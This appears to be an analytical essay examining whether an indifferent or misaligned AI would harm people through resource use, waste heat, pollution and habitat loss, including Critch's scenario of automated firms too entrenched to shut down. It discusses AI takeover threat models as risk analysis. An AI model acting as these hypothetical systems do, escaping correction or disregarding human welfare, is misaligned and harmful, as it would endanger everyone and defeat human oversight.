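An AI looking for refined material close at hand would do better with human possessions than with human bodies. According to *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, the world's 1.3 billion cars weigh about 2 billion tonnes, five times as much as all the people, and most of that is metal. *The mother of all battles* cites Elhacham and colleagues' finding that human-made objects, mainly concrete, bricks, asphalt, metals and plastic, now weigh about as much as all living things. Freitas thought the greatest near-term danger might come from simple replicators that consumed only one uniform, energy-rich substance, such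 as tyre rubber or the tar in roads. People could be in serious trouble if an AI recycled their cars, power lines and roads, even if it had no use for the carbon in their bodies.

Soares also argues that an AI that could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner would do so instead of trading with the person. He compares people to cows, which we keep because we can't yet turn the same parts into something more useful, and he expects the number of cows to collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat. But lab-grown meat would threaten cows even if nobody wanted their atoms, because farmers would stop paying for their feed and pasture. Likewise, an AI could build its better trading partner from coal and sand. It would have a reason to use the person's atoms only if it had run out of other atoms, or if the person was occupying something it needed.

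### Information

Living things, unlike coal, contain information found nowhere else, which might matter to an AI. A human genome has about 3 billion letters and fits into less than a gigabyte. A brain holds memories and skills in trillions of connections that nobody can yet read out in full. An AI that wanted to study evolution, predict how other civilisations think, or understand its own origins might value both kinds of information.

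This gives the AI a reason not to burn people before examining them, but the protection might not last. A cheek swab is enough to copy a genome, and reading a whole brain might destroy it. Once the AI had the record, the original would be useful to it only as 48 kilowatt-hours of fuel, unless living people kept producing something new that it wanted to observe. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he does not see this as a reason an AI would leave us alone.

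### When the gain could matter

The value of living matter as fuel depends on the size of the AI's industry. An industry that used as much electricity as the whole world does now could run on above-ground biomass for 38 years. If the industry doubled in size every year, the same stock would last less than five years. Burning biomass would also require boilers, turbines and harvesting machines, and an industry in its early years is more likely to be short of machines than short of fuel. Coal holds 15 to 30 times as much energy as all living things. Forests would therefore help most in the narrow case of a place with trees, spare power stations and no coal or gas.

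An AI in a hurry could find small gains more attractive. Soares suggests that extra energy from the biosphere would let an AI develop faster and reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. Christiano agrees that it would speed the AI up slightly but calls the benefit a "rounding error" compared with what the AI would give up to keep the Earth livable. The table supports him for any AI that can collect even a small part of the Sun's output, since the whole biosphere holds only as much energy as the Sun emits in 55 millionths of a second.

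He makes an exception for rival AIs at war, where a lead of a few days could decide which one gets most of the resources. An AI that heavily discounts the future might also take whatever it could burn today. However, Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI would discount much of the value of resources it could get only after a takeover, and it would be readier to accept a deal from humans.

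Even in these cases, an AI would gain far more from the land people use than from their bodies. About 290 square metres of maize can feed one person. Solar panels covering the same area would generate as much electricity in 15 hours as that person's body could supply. People have treated forests in the same way. Bar-On and colleagues report estimates that the total mass of plants has fallen by about half since civilisation began. People used some of the wood, but they cleared much of the forest for fields and pasture, and often burned the trees where they fell.

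Yudkowsky is right that nothing about a human body would stop an indifferent AI from using it, and the AI might well use the remains of people who had died for other reasons. But 48 kilowatt-hours per body would hardly justify the effort of killing people.

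## Waste heat and the temperature of the Earth

An AI that left people's bodies and fields alone could still make the Earth too hot for people. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as waste heat. A motor warms its bearings and the air around it, and a processor turns essentially all of its electricity into heat. The Earth gets rid of this heat only by radiating it into space as infrared light, and it must get warmer to radiate more.

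In the 1960s, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko estimated that, at the growth rates of his time, heat from human activity would be comparable with heat from the Sun in less than two hundred years (quoted in Balbi and Lingam, *Waste Heat and Habitability*, 2024).

### A formula for the warming

A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, which starts from absolute zero at −273°C and has the kelvin (K) as its unit. The Earth's surface averages *T*₀ = 288 K, or 15°C. The planet reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight it intercepts and absorbs the rest, *P*ₐ = 1.2 × 10^17 watts. In a steady climate, it radiates as much as it absorbs:

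*P*ₐ = *cT*₀⁴

Here *c* is a constant that depends on the planet's area and on how much infrared light the atmosphere lets out. If machines add power *P*, the surface warms to a temperature *T* at which the two sides balance again:

*P*ₐ + *P* = *cT*⁴

Dividing the second equation by the first removes *c* and gives

*T* = *T*₀(1 + *P*/*P*ₐ)^(1/4)

If the machines add 1 percent to the heat the Earth radiates, the surface warms from 288 K to 288.7 K, because temperature scales with the fourth root of radiated heat and the fourth root of 1.01 is 1.0025. The table shows larger cases.

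| Added power, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Times present energy use | Warming | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017% (today) | 1 | 0.01°C | 15°C |
| 1% | 60 | 0.7°C | 16°C |
| 10% | 600 | 7°C | 22°C |
| 100% | 6,000 | 54°C | 69°C |

Waste heat contributes very little to today's climate problem. Balbi and Lingam estimate it at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added. But about six doublings of energy use would raise it to 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and slightly more than three further doublings would raise it to 10 percent.

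### What the formula leaves out

The formula keeps the atmosphere and the planet's reflectivity fixed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. Climate scientists usually estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which traps about 4 watts per square metre, eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. If waste heat works the same way, the warming is about two and a half times what the formula gives, or 1.8°C in the 1 percent case.

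Balbi and Lingam checked their version of the formula against climate simulations of the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The agreement is only limited support for applying the formula to a planet heated all over, because winds carry much of a region's extra heat away, while a whole planet can lose heat only to space.

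The formula fails at high power. An atmosphere full of water vapour can radiate only about 280 to 300 watts per square metre, however hot the surface gets. The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight. If added heat exceeded roughly 17 to 25 percent of that, the total would be more than the planet could radiate, and the oceans would keep warming until they evaporated. Clouds and dry regions make the exact threshold uncertain, but the table's 69°C for the 100 percent case is certainly too low.

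Waste heat is also concentrated where the machines are. It already noticeably warms large, dense cities. If an industry releasing heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs were all in the Sahara, it would add about 130 watts per square metre there, roughly half as much as the desert gets from the Sun. Distance would partly protect people elsewhere, though nobody knows how such a hot spot would affect winds and rain.

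The ocean delays the warming. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) cites an estimate that the Earth absorbs 4.76 × 10^23 joules, mostly in the upper ocean, for each degree it warms over a few decades. An industry that doubled every year would have released only about 5.5 × 10^23 joules by the time it grew to the size in the 10 percent case, enough to warm the Earth by little more than 1°C. Land would warm sooner than the sea, but most of the 7°C of warming would still be to come. A fast-growing industry could therefore reach a dangerous size before much warming was measured.

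### Which power sources add heat

Using coal, uranium or the heavy hydrogen that would fuel fusion reactors heats the planet by releasing energy that would otherwise stay locked up. A typical nuclear power station adds about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, because two-thirds of the reactor's heat goes straight into the air or water. A hundred times today's electricity could come from 400,000 reactors on a twelfth of today's cropland, but they would warm the Earth by about 0.65°C before any feedbacks. Ten times as many reactors would warm it by more than 6°C.

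A shortage of fuel would not prevent this. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate that fusing the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans could yield 1.6 × 10^31 joules. That is as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in four million years.

Satellites that beam solar power to the ground bring in energy that would otherwise have missed the Earth. They heat the planet less than a reactor with the same output, because the heat lost in their panels stays in space, but all the energy the receivers collect still ends up as heat on Earth.

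Wind turbines and solar panels on the ground mostly redirect energy that would have become heat anyway. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, therefore call them "thermodynamically safe". This is nearly right for wind, but solar panels are often darker than the ground they cover. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on pale desert that reflects 35 and absorbs 65. Panels that reflect 10 would absorb 90, turning 20 into electricity and 70 immediately into heat. Once somebody uses the electricity, all 90 have become heat, 25 more than the bare desert would have produced. A nuclear station supplying the same 20 units of electricity would have added 60. On dark forest or grassland, the panels might add almost no heat.

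Completely covering all the deserts with such panels would generate nearly 300 times today's electricity and warm the planet by up to about 0.7°C, not counting feedbacks. Balbi and Lingam's limiting case is a planet covered entirely in panels that reflect nothing. By their formula, it would warm by about 27°C, even though all its energy would come from ordinary sunlight.

An AI could offset its heat by reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere or shades in space. If its heat equaled 10 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, it would have to cut that sunlight by 10 percent, and crops would lose about that much light. If its heat equaled 100 percent, it would have to block the Sun completely, which would keep the climate mild for people but leave no light for plants to grow.

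### Years to the Kelvin limit

Nachtrieb, of MIT's business school, and Smith, of the rocket company Blue Origin, define the "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat raises the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. They start from present world energy use *D*, which they put at 633 billion billion joules a year, and let it grow at a constant rate *r* from sources that add heat. The limit arrives after *t* = *k*/*r* years, where

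*k* = ln[(*P*ₐ/*D*)((373/*T*₀)⁴ − 1)]

The expression in square brackets is the factor by which energy use has to grow before the surface boils. Nachtrieb and Smith get *k* ≈ 10, so the surface would boil after 333 years of 3 percent annual growth, or 67 years at 15 percent.

The value of 10 for *k* depends on setting *T*₀ to about 255 K, the temperature the Earth would have if its atmosphere trapped no heat. With the actual surface temperature of 288 K, *k* is 9.3 and the times fall to 310 and 62 years. The change is small because *k* is a logarithm, so an error of a factor of two in the power needed moves the date by only one doubling time.

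The 15 percent growth rate is a much weaker assumption. It comes from the recent growth of data centres, which used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all the energy humanity uses. If data centres alone grew that fast, they would take about 40 years to match today's total energy use and about a century to boil the Earth's surface.

Smith's employer has a commercial interest in the conclusion that growth will have to move into space, which the paper calls "the obvious next step". Balbi and Lingam, who work at universities, reach a similar result, so the basic physics does not depend on that interest. The paper's separate simulation is harder to accept, because its fusion plants run until they use up the oceans' deuterium in about 2200, although by the paper's own formula the surface would have boiled decades earlier.

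*The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) makes the more important criticism that the planet would become uninhabitable for people long before it boiled. Balbi and Lingam use two lower thresholds. They take 6°C of rapid warming from simulations in which the loss of some species kills off others that depend on them, and 42°C from models of when a planet starts losing its water to space. Earlier researchers had used 12°C, based on human heat stress, but Balbi and Lingam think that limit may be too high because it ignores how species depend on each other. The next table applies the simple formula to all three thresholds and to boiling.

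| Warming | Times present energy use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth | Years if energy use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 520 | 208 | 42 | 9 |
| 12°C | 1,070 | 233 | 47 | 10 |
| 42°C | 4,400 | 280 | 56 | 12 |
| 85°C (boiling) | 11,000 | 310 | 62 | 13 |

These are the years until industry is large enough to cause the warming, which the ocean would then delay. Climate feedbacks would make all the dates earlier. With the usual estimate of their strength, 6°C of warming would take about 200 times present energy use rather than 520.

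Balbi and Lingam conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1 percent a year can keep an Earth-like planet habitable for less than about 1,000 years. It can then die out, stop growing, or move its energy use into space. Tipler and Schmidhuber expect AIs to move, and waste heat gives AIs a reason to do so that doesn't depend on their preferences. But Balbi and Lingam leave open whether a civilisation would move its energy use before damaging its planet.

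### A countdown of six and a half years

William Zhu and Lei Zhu reach a much earlier date. They write in Part II that without drastic changes, heat from human activity will cross critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. They take 1.5°C of warming as the threshold and assume that 0.3°C remains, which corresponds to 1.42 × 10^23 joules. The Earth now gains 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year, so at that rate it would reach the threshold in about 6.5 years.

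The division is correct, but the Zhus call the whole gain "waste heat". Nearly all of it is heat from sunlight that greenhouse gases trap. The energy people use equals about 3 percent of the gain, and the energy data centres use equals less than 0.01 percent. At their present rate, data centres would need about 80,000 years to release 1.42 × 10^23 joules. The Zhus themselves call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". They also treat 1.5°C as the point where the global ecosystem collapses, which few climate scientists would accept.

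Their earlier paper relies on a fixed limit to how much heat the Earth can shed, but gives no value for it. It describes the planet as already close to that limit. This is wrong, at least until water vapour limits the increase, because a slightly warmer Earth radiates more heat under the fourth-power law. The danger is the temperature the Earth would have to reach to shed the extra heat.

The Zhus hope that AI will prevent more waste heat than it produces by running shipping, factories and governments more efficiently. This could work while AI uses little power, but AI cannot save more power than people use, which is 2 × 10^13 watts. An AI industry that used more than that would add heat overall even if it had eliminated every other use of power.

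The first paper recommends moving computers off the Earth to isolate their heat, while Part II says that vacuum cools too poorly for this to work on a large scale. The first paper has the stronger case, because the radiators would be smaller than the solar panels. A radiator at 27°C gives off about 900 watts per square metre from its two sides, so radiating a gigawatt takes just over a square kilometre. The solar panels to supply that gigawatt in orbit would cover more than three times that area.

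### What people, crops and chips can stand

People cool themselves mainly by sweating, which works less well in humid air, so researchers use the wet-bulb temperature. This is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, and it is the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed that six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C would kill even a healthy person at rest. According to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*, Sherwood and Huber calculated that the world would have to warm by 5 to 7°C before some places passed that limit every year. Researchers using later models found that it could happen occasionally around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia after 3 to 4°C of warming.

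Experiments have since lowered the estimated limit. Researchers put volunteers in a climate chamber and raise the heat or humidity until their body temperature begins to rise steadily. *Why not 35 C* reports that this happened in young, healthy adults at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6°C in warm, humid air. Meade and colleagues found a range of 26 to 31°C, according to Grist. Above this threshold the body can no longer shed heat as fast as it gains it, which is not immediately fatal. But *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* puts the limits of survival at 25.8 to 34.1°C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7°C for older ones, with the lowest values in dry heat.

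Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, used a US Army model of the body and found that people doing very little could cope with an air temperature of 34°C at 95 percent humidity, or 50°C at 5 percent. People can use air conditioning if they have power for it, but farm animals and field workers mostly go without.

Crops are no hardier. Rice sets little grain if it flowers at temperatures much above 35°C, and maize pollen starts to die at around 38°C. Wild plants as a group can tolerate more heat. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) discusses 65°C as an upper limit for land plants, but people could not live on the plants that still grew at that temperature.

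Manufacturers typically rate ordinary computer chips for air up to about 70°C, and the silicon inside can run at 85 to 105°C. Chips for cars and aircraft often tolerate 125°C, although hotter silicon leaks more current and wears out sooner. Circuits made of silicon carbide have run for months at around 500°C, but they have had at most a few thousand transistors, compared with tens of billions in an AI processor. An AI would therefore need a great deal of progress in electronics to operate on a very hot planet, but none to operate at 40°C outdoors, since data centres can already release their heat into air that warm.

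### Lovelock's case for a cool Earth

The British scientist James Lovelock argued that machines would want to keep the planet cool for their own sake. He was known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things together regulate the Earth's climate and keep it fit for life. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that fully electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, would soon surpass people.

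In the book extract *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, Lovelock (2020) writes that cyborgs will need people "and the whole organic world" to regulate the climate, so "Gaia will keep the peace". He told BBC Science Focus (*James Lovelock*) that nowhere else in the Solar System would suit them better than the Earth. He reaches much the same comforting conclusion as Tipler and Schmidhuber, although he assumes the machines will stay on Earth rather than leave.

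Lovelock's temperature limit is 47°C. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract, he supports it partly with an experiment from the 1940s in which he and a colleague burned their own skin and found that temperatures below 50°C caused no burns within five minutes. The experiment is good evidence about skin but provides none about silicon. His stronger reason is that an ocean planet averaging 47°C would fill its air with water vapour and keep heating towards a state like that of Venus, where "even silicon-based intelligence would face an impossible environment". The figure fits the models that Balbi and Lingam cite, in which a planet starts losing its water at 320 to 340 K, or 47 to 67°C.

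Lovelock is therefore right that machines on an ocean planet have an upper temperature limit, and reaching it would not take much more power than reaching ours. If feedbacks keep their usual strength, warming of 12°C would take added heat of about 7 percent of absorbed sunlight, and runaway heating would begin at 17 to 25 percent. An industry would go from the first level to the second in one or two doublings of its power use. An AI that stopped growing just short of its own limit would already have made the Earth too hot for most people.

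The temperature ranges that suit machines and people also differ at the cold end, which Lovelock doesn't consider. An AI might prefer an Earth well below its present temperature because cold air would make its machines easier to cool. Cutting absorbed sunlight by 10 percent would lower the average temperature by more than 7°C, a bigger drop than in the last ice age, and farming would fail across much of the world.

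The other half of Lovelock's argument is that machines could not keep the planet cool without living things. Appleyard, the journalist who helped him finish the book, gives the example of a conifer, which stays cooler than a slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water. This might be a reason for machines to keep forests and plankton, but London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny* objects that it isn't clear why Gaia would need humans. Lovelock also suggests that the machines could cool the Earth with mirrors, in which case they might not need the forests either. The long-term threat he has in mind, the slow brightening of the Sun, won't become serious for several hundred million years.

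Lovelock writes that the machines need organic life "initially at least", but he did not expect peace between them to last. In *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, Powell (2019) reports Lovelock's view that the machines might later replace green plants with electronic ones that generate power. Oxygen would then run low, and "organic Gaia will probably die."

### Cold computing

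Another reason to run computers cold is that the minimum heat they must release falls with temperature. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *k*_B*T* ln 2 joules of heat, where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the computer's absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, and at a tenth of that temperature it is a tenth as much. Zhu and Zhu note in Part II that real circuits release about 100,000 times the minimum, so engineers can still make them far more efficient without cooling them.

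Refrigeration does not reduce the total heat released by a computer that is already near the minimum for each bit it erases. Suppose a chip runs at *T*₁ and the air outside is at *T*₂. A perfect refrigerator that removes heat *Q* from the chip releases *QT*₂/*T*₁ outdoors, including the energy it needs to run. If *Q* is *k*_B*T*₁ ln 2, the minimum heat from erasing one bit, the total is *k*_B*T*₂ ln 2, which is what the chip would have released at the outdoor temperature. An ideal computer therefore releases less heat per erased bit only if its surroundings are colder.

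On Earth, the efficiency gained by staying cool is too small to favour restraint. Warming the planet by 12°C would raise the minimum energy per bit by 4 percent, but the industry that caused this warming would use hundreds of times as much energy as humanity does now. An AI that held back to save the 4 percent would lose nearly all the computing it could have done. If its circuits leaked too much current in the heat, it could put the most sensitive ones in polar regions or the deep sea.

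The gain from running computers colder could be large in space, where the background sky is at 2.7 K. A computer at 30 K could in principle do ten times as much computation with the same energy as one at 300 K. However, a radiator at 30 K sheds only a ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre, so the computer would need a thousand times the radiator area to work at the same speed. It would also need permanent shade or a place far from the Sun. An AI that had plenty of material but was short of energy might well move its computers outward for this reason. Its factories on Earth could still run at whatever temperature their parts could stand.

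## Pollution, altered air and lost habitat

Incidental destruction is harm that an agent causes as a side effect, without wanting either the harm or anything the victim has. Machines could kill people this way by giving off waste heat, by releasing poisons, or by putting mines and buildings where people live or grow crops.

Factories limit their emissions mainly because the emissions hurt people who can object. Suppose trapping a copper smelter's sulphur dioxide would cost $2 million a year and prevent $30 million of damage to its neighbours' lungs and crops. The smelter saves money by releasing the gas until the neighbours sue or the government steps in. American emissions of sulphur dioxide have fallen by more than 90 percent since 1980, largely because the law made power stations clean their smoke or burn something else. An AI whose machines didn't breathe, and which nobody could sue or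 fine, would have no reason to spend the $2 million for its neighbours' sake. It might still trap the gas to make sulphuric acid, as many smelters do today.

An AI that was indifferent to people would also limit pollution that damaged its own equipment. The US government began taking lead out of petrol in the 1970s partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. That reason would have applied even if lead did not harm children's brains. However, carmakers had fitted the converters only to protect people's health.

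An AI that follows its instructions can also pollute if they don't account for the damage. In a warning reported by the University of Cambridge, researchers describe a farming AI that aims only for the highest short-term crop yield. It might spread so much pesticide and fertiliser that it poisons wildlife and waterways. The farm's owners could at least change its instructions once they noticed the harm.

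### Doses for people, crops and machines

The table compares what some industrial by-products do to living things and to machines. The figures are rounded from public-health limits and engineering data. Radiation doses are in gray (joules of absorbed energy per kilogram).

| By-product | Level that harms people or crops | Effect on machines |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride, from etching chips | Life-threatening at 30 parts per million in air; injures sensitive plants below 1 part per billion | Eats into glass and corrodes metal |
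| PFAS, long-lasting fluorine compounds used in making chips | US limit of 4 parts per trillion in drinking water for the two best-known kinds | None |
| Acid and dissolved copper, from mines | Copper kills trout at tens of parts per billion; many crops grow poorly in soil below about pH 5 | Acid attacks steel and concrete, but not most plastics |
| Sulphur dioxide, from coal and smelters | World Health Organization daily guideline of about 15 parts per billion | Speeds up corrosion of copper and silver above about 10 parts per billion |
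| Fine soot | Death rates rise about 8 percent for every 10 micrograms per cubic metre that people breathe over the years | Dims solar panels and clogs filters |
| Radiation | 4 to 5 gray at once kills about half of people without treatment | Ordinary chips fail at roughly 50 to several hundred gray; chips hardened for space survive 1,000 or more |

PFAS are the best example for the objectors' opponents, because machines use them as seals and lubricants and aren't harmed by them. One gram can bring 250 million litres of water up to the American limit. But the limit reflects a raised lifetime risk of cancer and other diseases, so water well above it would make people ill but not wipe them out.

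Chip factories also use carbon tetrafluoride, a gas that hardly reacts and stays in the air for about 50,000 years. It would harm people by trapping heat. About 620 million tonnes of it would warm the planet as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and industry now releases roughly 15,000 tonnes a year. If releases doubled every year, they would add up to that amount in about 15 years. But if the industry's energy use doubled just as fast, its waste heat would already have overheated the Earth by then. Known reserves of fluorspar, the main fluorine ore, contain only about a quarter of the fluorine needed to make that much gas, but phosphate rock contains several times the amount needed.

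A mine that digs ore with 0.5 percent copper leaves 199 tonnes of crushed rock for every tonne of metal. The rock often contains pyrite, an iron sulphide, and a tonne of pyrite exposed to air and rain can produce 1.6 tonnes of sulphuric acid. At Iron Mountain in California, scientists have measured mine water more acidic than car battery acid. A river polluted by such water can lose its fish for many kilometres, and farmers can't irrigate with it.

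People already live with a good deal of pollution. IPBES's *Nature's Dangerous Decline 'Unprecedented'; Species Extinction Rates 'Accelerating'* (2019), a summary from an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, reports that industry dumps 300 to 400 million tonnes of heavy metals, solvents, toxic sludge and other wastes into the world's waters every year. One year's waste would come to about 0.3 parts per billion if spread evenly through the oceans, so the worst harm stays near rivers and coasts. If the dumping doubled every year, the total would pass 30 parts per billion in about seven years. Dissolved copper can kill trout at that level, although most of the waste is less toxic than copper and much of the metal would sink to the seabed.

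Air pollution kills slowly, and populations can keep growing despite it. Delhi's air has averaged around 100 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, 20 times the World Health Organization's guideline. This may shorten residents' lives by some eight years, but the city is still growing. A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* estimated that pollution of all kinds killed 9 million people in 2019, about a sixth of all deaths, while the world's population rose by some 80 million. Air several times worse than Delhi's over every farm and town would be a catastrophe, but it would probably not cause human extinction.

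Radioactive waste could do more harm. A one-gigawatt reactor produces about 35 kilograms of caesium-137 a year, slightly more than Chernobyl released in 1986. That release led governments to close over 4,000 square kilometres of land. Supplying a hundred times today's electricity could take 400,000 such reactors, which would produce about half a million times the Chernobyl release each year. If a hundredth of one year's caesium escaped and spread in the same way, it would contaminate about 20 million square kilometres, more than all the world's cropland. The caesium stays inside the solid fuel unless the fuel overheats or corrodes, so a careful operator would release almost none, but an operator that didn't mind leaks might leave old fuel where it was.

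A misaligned AI might mind radioactive contamination, though, if it needed machines to work nearby. On the roof of the wrecked Chernobyl reactor, remote-controlled machines broke down, and more than 3,000 men cleared the debris by hand in shifts of a few minutes at most. Any of these men would have died if he had stayed as long as the machines did, but machines tolerate radiation only if they are designed for it.

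### Clean factories in dirty places

Some machines need cleaner air than people do. Under one widely used industrial standard, air counts as mild for electronics only if it contains less than about 3 parts per billion of hydrogen sulphide, a gas that tarnishes copper and silver. Workers can breathe 10,000 parts per billion for ten minutes under American safety guidance. Salt also damages machines. Bare steel loses up to 25 micrometres of thickness a year in mild country air and can lose 200 on a polluted coast.

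Chip factories are even more sensitive to contamination. Ordinary room air can hold 35 million particles of half a micrometre or larger in each cubic metre, while a typical clean room allows about 3,500. Factories rinse wafers in water so pure that engineers measure its impurities in parts per trillion, and a large plant can use tens of millions of litres a day.

A factory cleans only the air and water it takes in, so needing clean supplies would give an AI little reason to keep the whole planet clean. Chip plants in Singapore use treated sewage, and filters and sealed cooling systems let data centres operate in smoggy cities. Dirtier surroundings raise the cost of purification a little, but people need clean air and water everywhere they live and farm, including open fields where the air can't be filtered.

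An AI that ran on solar power would have a better reason to limit smoke and dust. Dirt on panels cuts the output of the world's solar farms by roughly 3 to 4 percent, and haze cuts it further by dimming the sunlight. Such an AI would share farmers' interest in clear skies, but that wouldn't give it a reason to limit dissolved copper, PFAS or other pollutants that don't block sunlight.

### Could machines get rid of the oxygen?

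Oxygen and moisture together make steel rust. NACE International, an engineers' association, estimated in 2016 that corrosion costs the world $2.5 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of global GDP. Robots that stayed on Earth might therefore prefer air without oxygen or moisture.

The air holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, so removing it would be a very large project. Today's separation plants use around 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity to extract a tonne. At that rate, extracting all of it would take as much energy as humanity uses in 1,400 years. As a liquid at −183°C, the oxygen would fill the Caspian Sea 13 times. If an AI industry used 500 times as much energy as humanity does, its waste heat would warm the planet by about 6°C. If ending corrosion saved that industry 3.4 percent of its energy, it would take about 80 years to save as much energy as the extraction used. The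 AI would also have to stop the oceans from evaporating to keep its steel dry.

Computers may well run more reliably without air like ours, but a misaligned AI could get most of that benefit by sealing them in containers or buildings rather than changing the atmosphere. Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel cylinder full of dry nitrogen and left it on the seabed off Orkney for two years. The company reported in 2020 that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. Its engineers thought the main reasons were the lack of oxygen and moisture and the absence of people to bump into things.

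Industry would not use up the oxygen by accident either. Burning 20,000 billion tonnes of coal, Freitas's highest estimate of the world's supply, would lower oxygen from 21 percent of the air to about 20 percent. People in La Rinconada, Peru, live at 5,100 metres with little more than half the oxygen available at sea level. Making metal and silicon from rock can release oxygen. A factory that splits sand with electricity frees 1.1 tonnes of oxygen for every tonne of silicon it makes.

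Lovelock expected oxygen to run low if machines replaced green plants with electronic ones. Oxygen would indeed fall, but the decay of everything now alive would consume only about a thousandth of the oxygen in the air. The weathering of rocks would take millions of years to remove the rest, so people would starve long before they had trouble breathing.

### Ellen and Landry's argument from what machines need

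Some people argue that machines would reshape the planet even if no human or machine planned it. Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, sets out a version of this argument that he learned from his mentor, the systems theorist Forrest Landry. He defines a general AI as any machinery that can keep itself going without people. An economy that had automated every mine, chemical plant, chip factory and assembly line would count.

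Parts of such a system wear out, so it has to make replacements. The replacements vary because the system learns new code and builds hardware in new arrangements. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help similar parts last and multiply, so these variants become more common. Ellen calls the result "substrate-needs convergence". Unlike instrumental convergence, in which an agent seeks resources because its plans require them, it doesn't require any part to have a plan. Similarly, the hair-like projections on small dinosaurs' front legs turned into feathers without the dinosaurs planning it.

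According to the argument, human bodies run on chemical reactions that work only near room temperature. Hardware is more like rock, stable in ordinary conditions and workable only under extreme ones, and chips don't need oxygen. In a reply to readers of *The Control Problem*, Ellen says the conditions that suit machines are extreme temperatures, little oxygen and water, and toxic chemicals. The Earth is much further from those conditions than from the ones people need, so machines would have more to change. He calls this difference the "terraforming gap". In a shorter version, *The convergent dynamic we missed*, he calls the outcome for people "toxic". Landry estimates that the process would cause extinctions across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years.

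Ellen and Landry apply this even to an AI that starts out caring about people. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped edit, breaks the case into nine steps. The fifth is that an AI would need more control over its own parts than any system can have. The immune system, for example, kills most cells that turn cancerous but misses a few. The summary adds that people limit their damage to nature partly because they would die without it, whereas an AI on "a different substrate" has no such built-in reason.

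Readers on both sides thought the fifth step mattered most. One critic of *The Control Problem* answered that a well-meaning AI would see the danger and choose another policy. Ellen replied that no AI can track every effect of its own parts, because the tracking takes more parts, which have effects of their own. An AI can't track every effect, but it wouldn't have to follow every molecule to notice sulphur dioxide rising over a continent. Pollution that threatened everybody would be among the easiest effects to measure. Ellen offers no formal proof in the essay and no calculation for the figure of 500 years.

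With a misaligned AI, the dispute about control matters less, because such an AI would have no wish to correct the harm. The argument depends more on its seventh step, that machines and living things have incompatible needs. The summary treats this as uncontroversial and cites the deadly heat and chemicals used on silicon wafers. But wafers need those conditions only inside sealed chambers of a few cubic metres, in factories where thousands of people work, often in the middle of cities.

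Selection wouldn't push machines very hard towards changing the whole atmosphere, either. If one group of factories spent a tenth of its energy removing oxygen from the air, every other factory would rust less too, without spending that energy. The others would have more energy left for copying themselves, and the group that removed the oxygen would fall behind. Dumping waste is the opposite case, since it saves the polluter money and spreads the harm over everyone. Ellen and Landry's argument therefore gives much more reason to expect careless pollution than deliberate terraforming.

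Living things have changed the atmosphere this way before. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the air as waste from bacteria that lived on sunlight. It is thought to have killed much of the older life, which could not tolerate it. The bacteria did not benefit from the oxygen and could not stop producing it. But the change took many millions of years, and an industry that doubled every year would run into other limits or leave the planet far sooner.

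Another critic, in the discussion of *The Control Problem*, pointed out that machines could use the rest of the Solar System. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to agree to move to another island. Even if many machines left, some would stay, and they would need only a few decades to end civilisation. Schmidhuber's claim that the AIs that stay behind won't matter may hold for the galaxy but not for the Earth.

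### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the story about robots covering farmland with solar panels, tells a related one in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). In it, companies automate management, then engineering, then nearly everything else, because companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other. People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the companies are too well defended to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines don't, gradually run out or become unusable.

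Critch names no villain because competition rewards production whoever is in charge, so replacing one company or one AI would change little. Much as in the smelter example, the neighbours can object at first, then find it awkward to object, and finally can be ignored. Going by the figures above, oxygen is the weak item on his list, and water and farmland are much easier to ruin.

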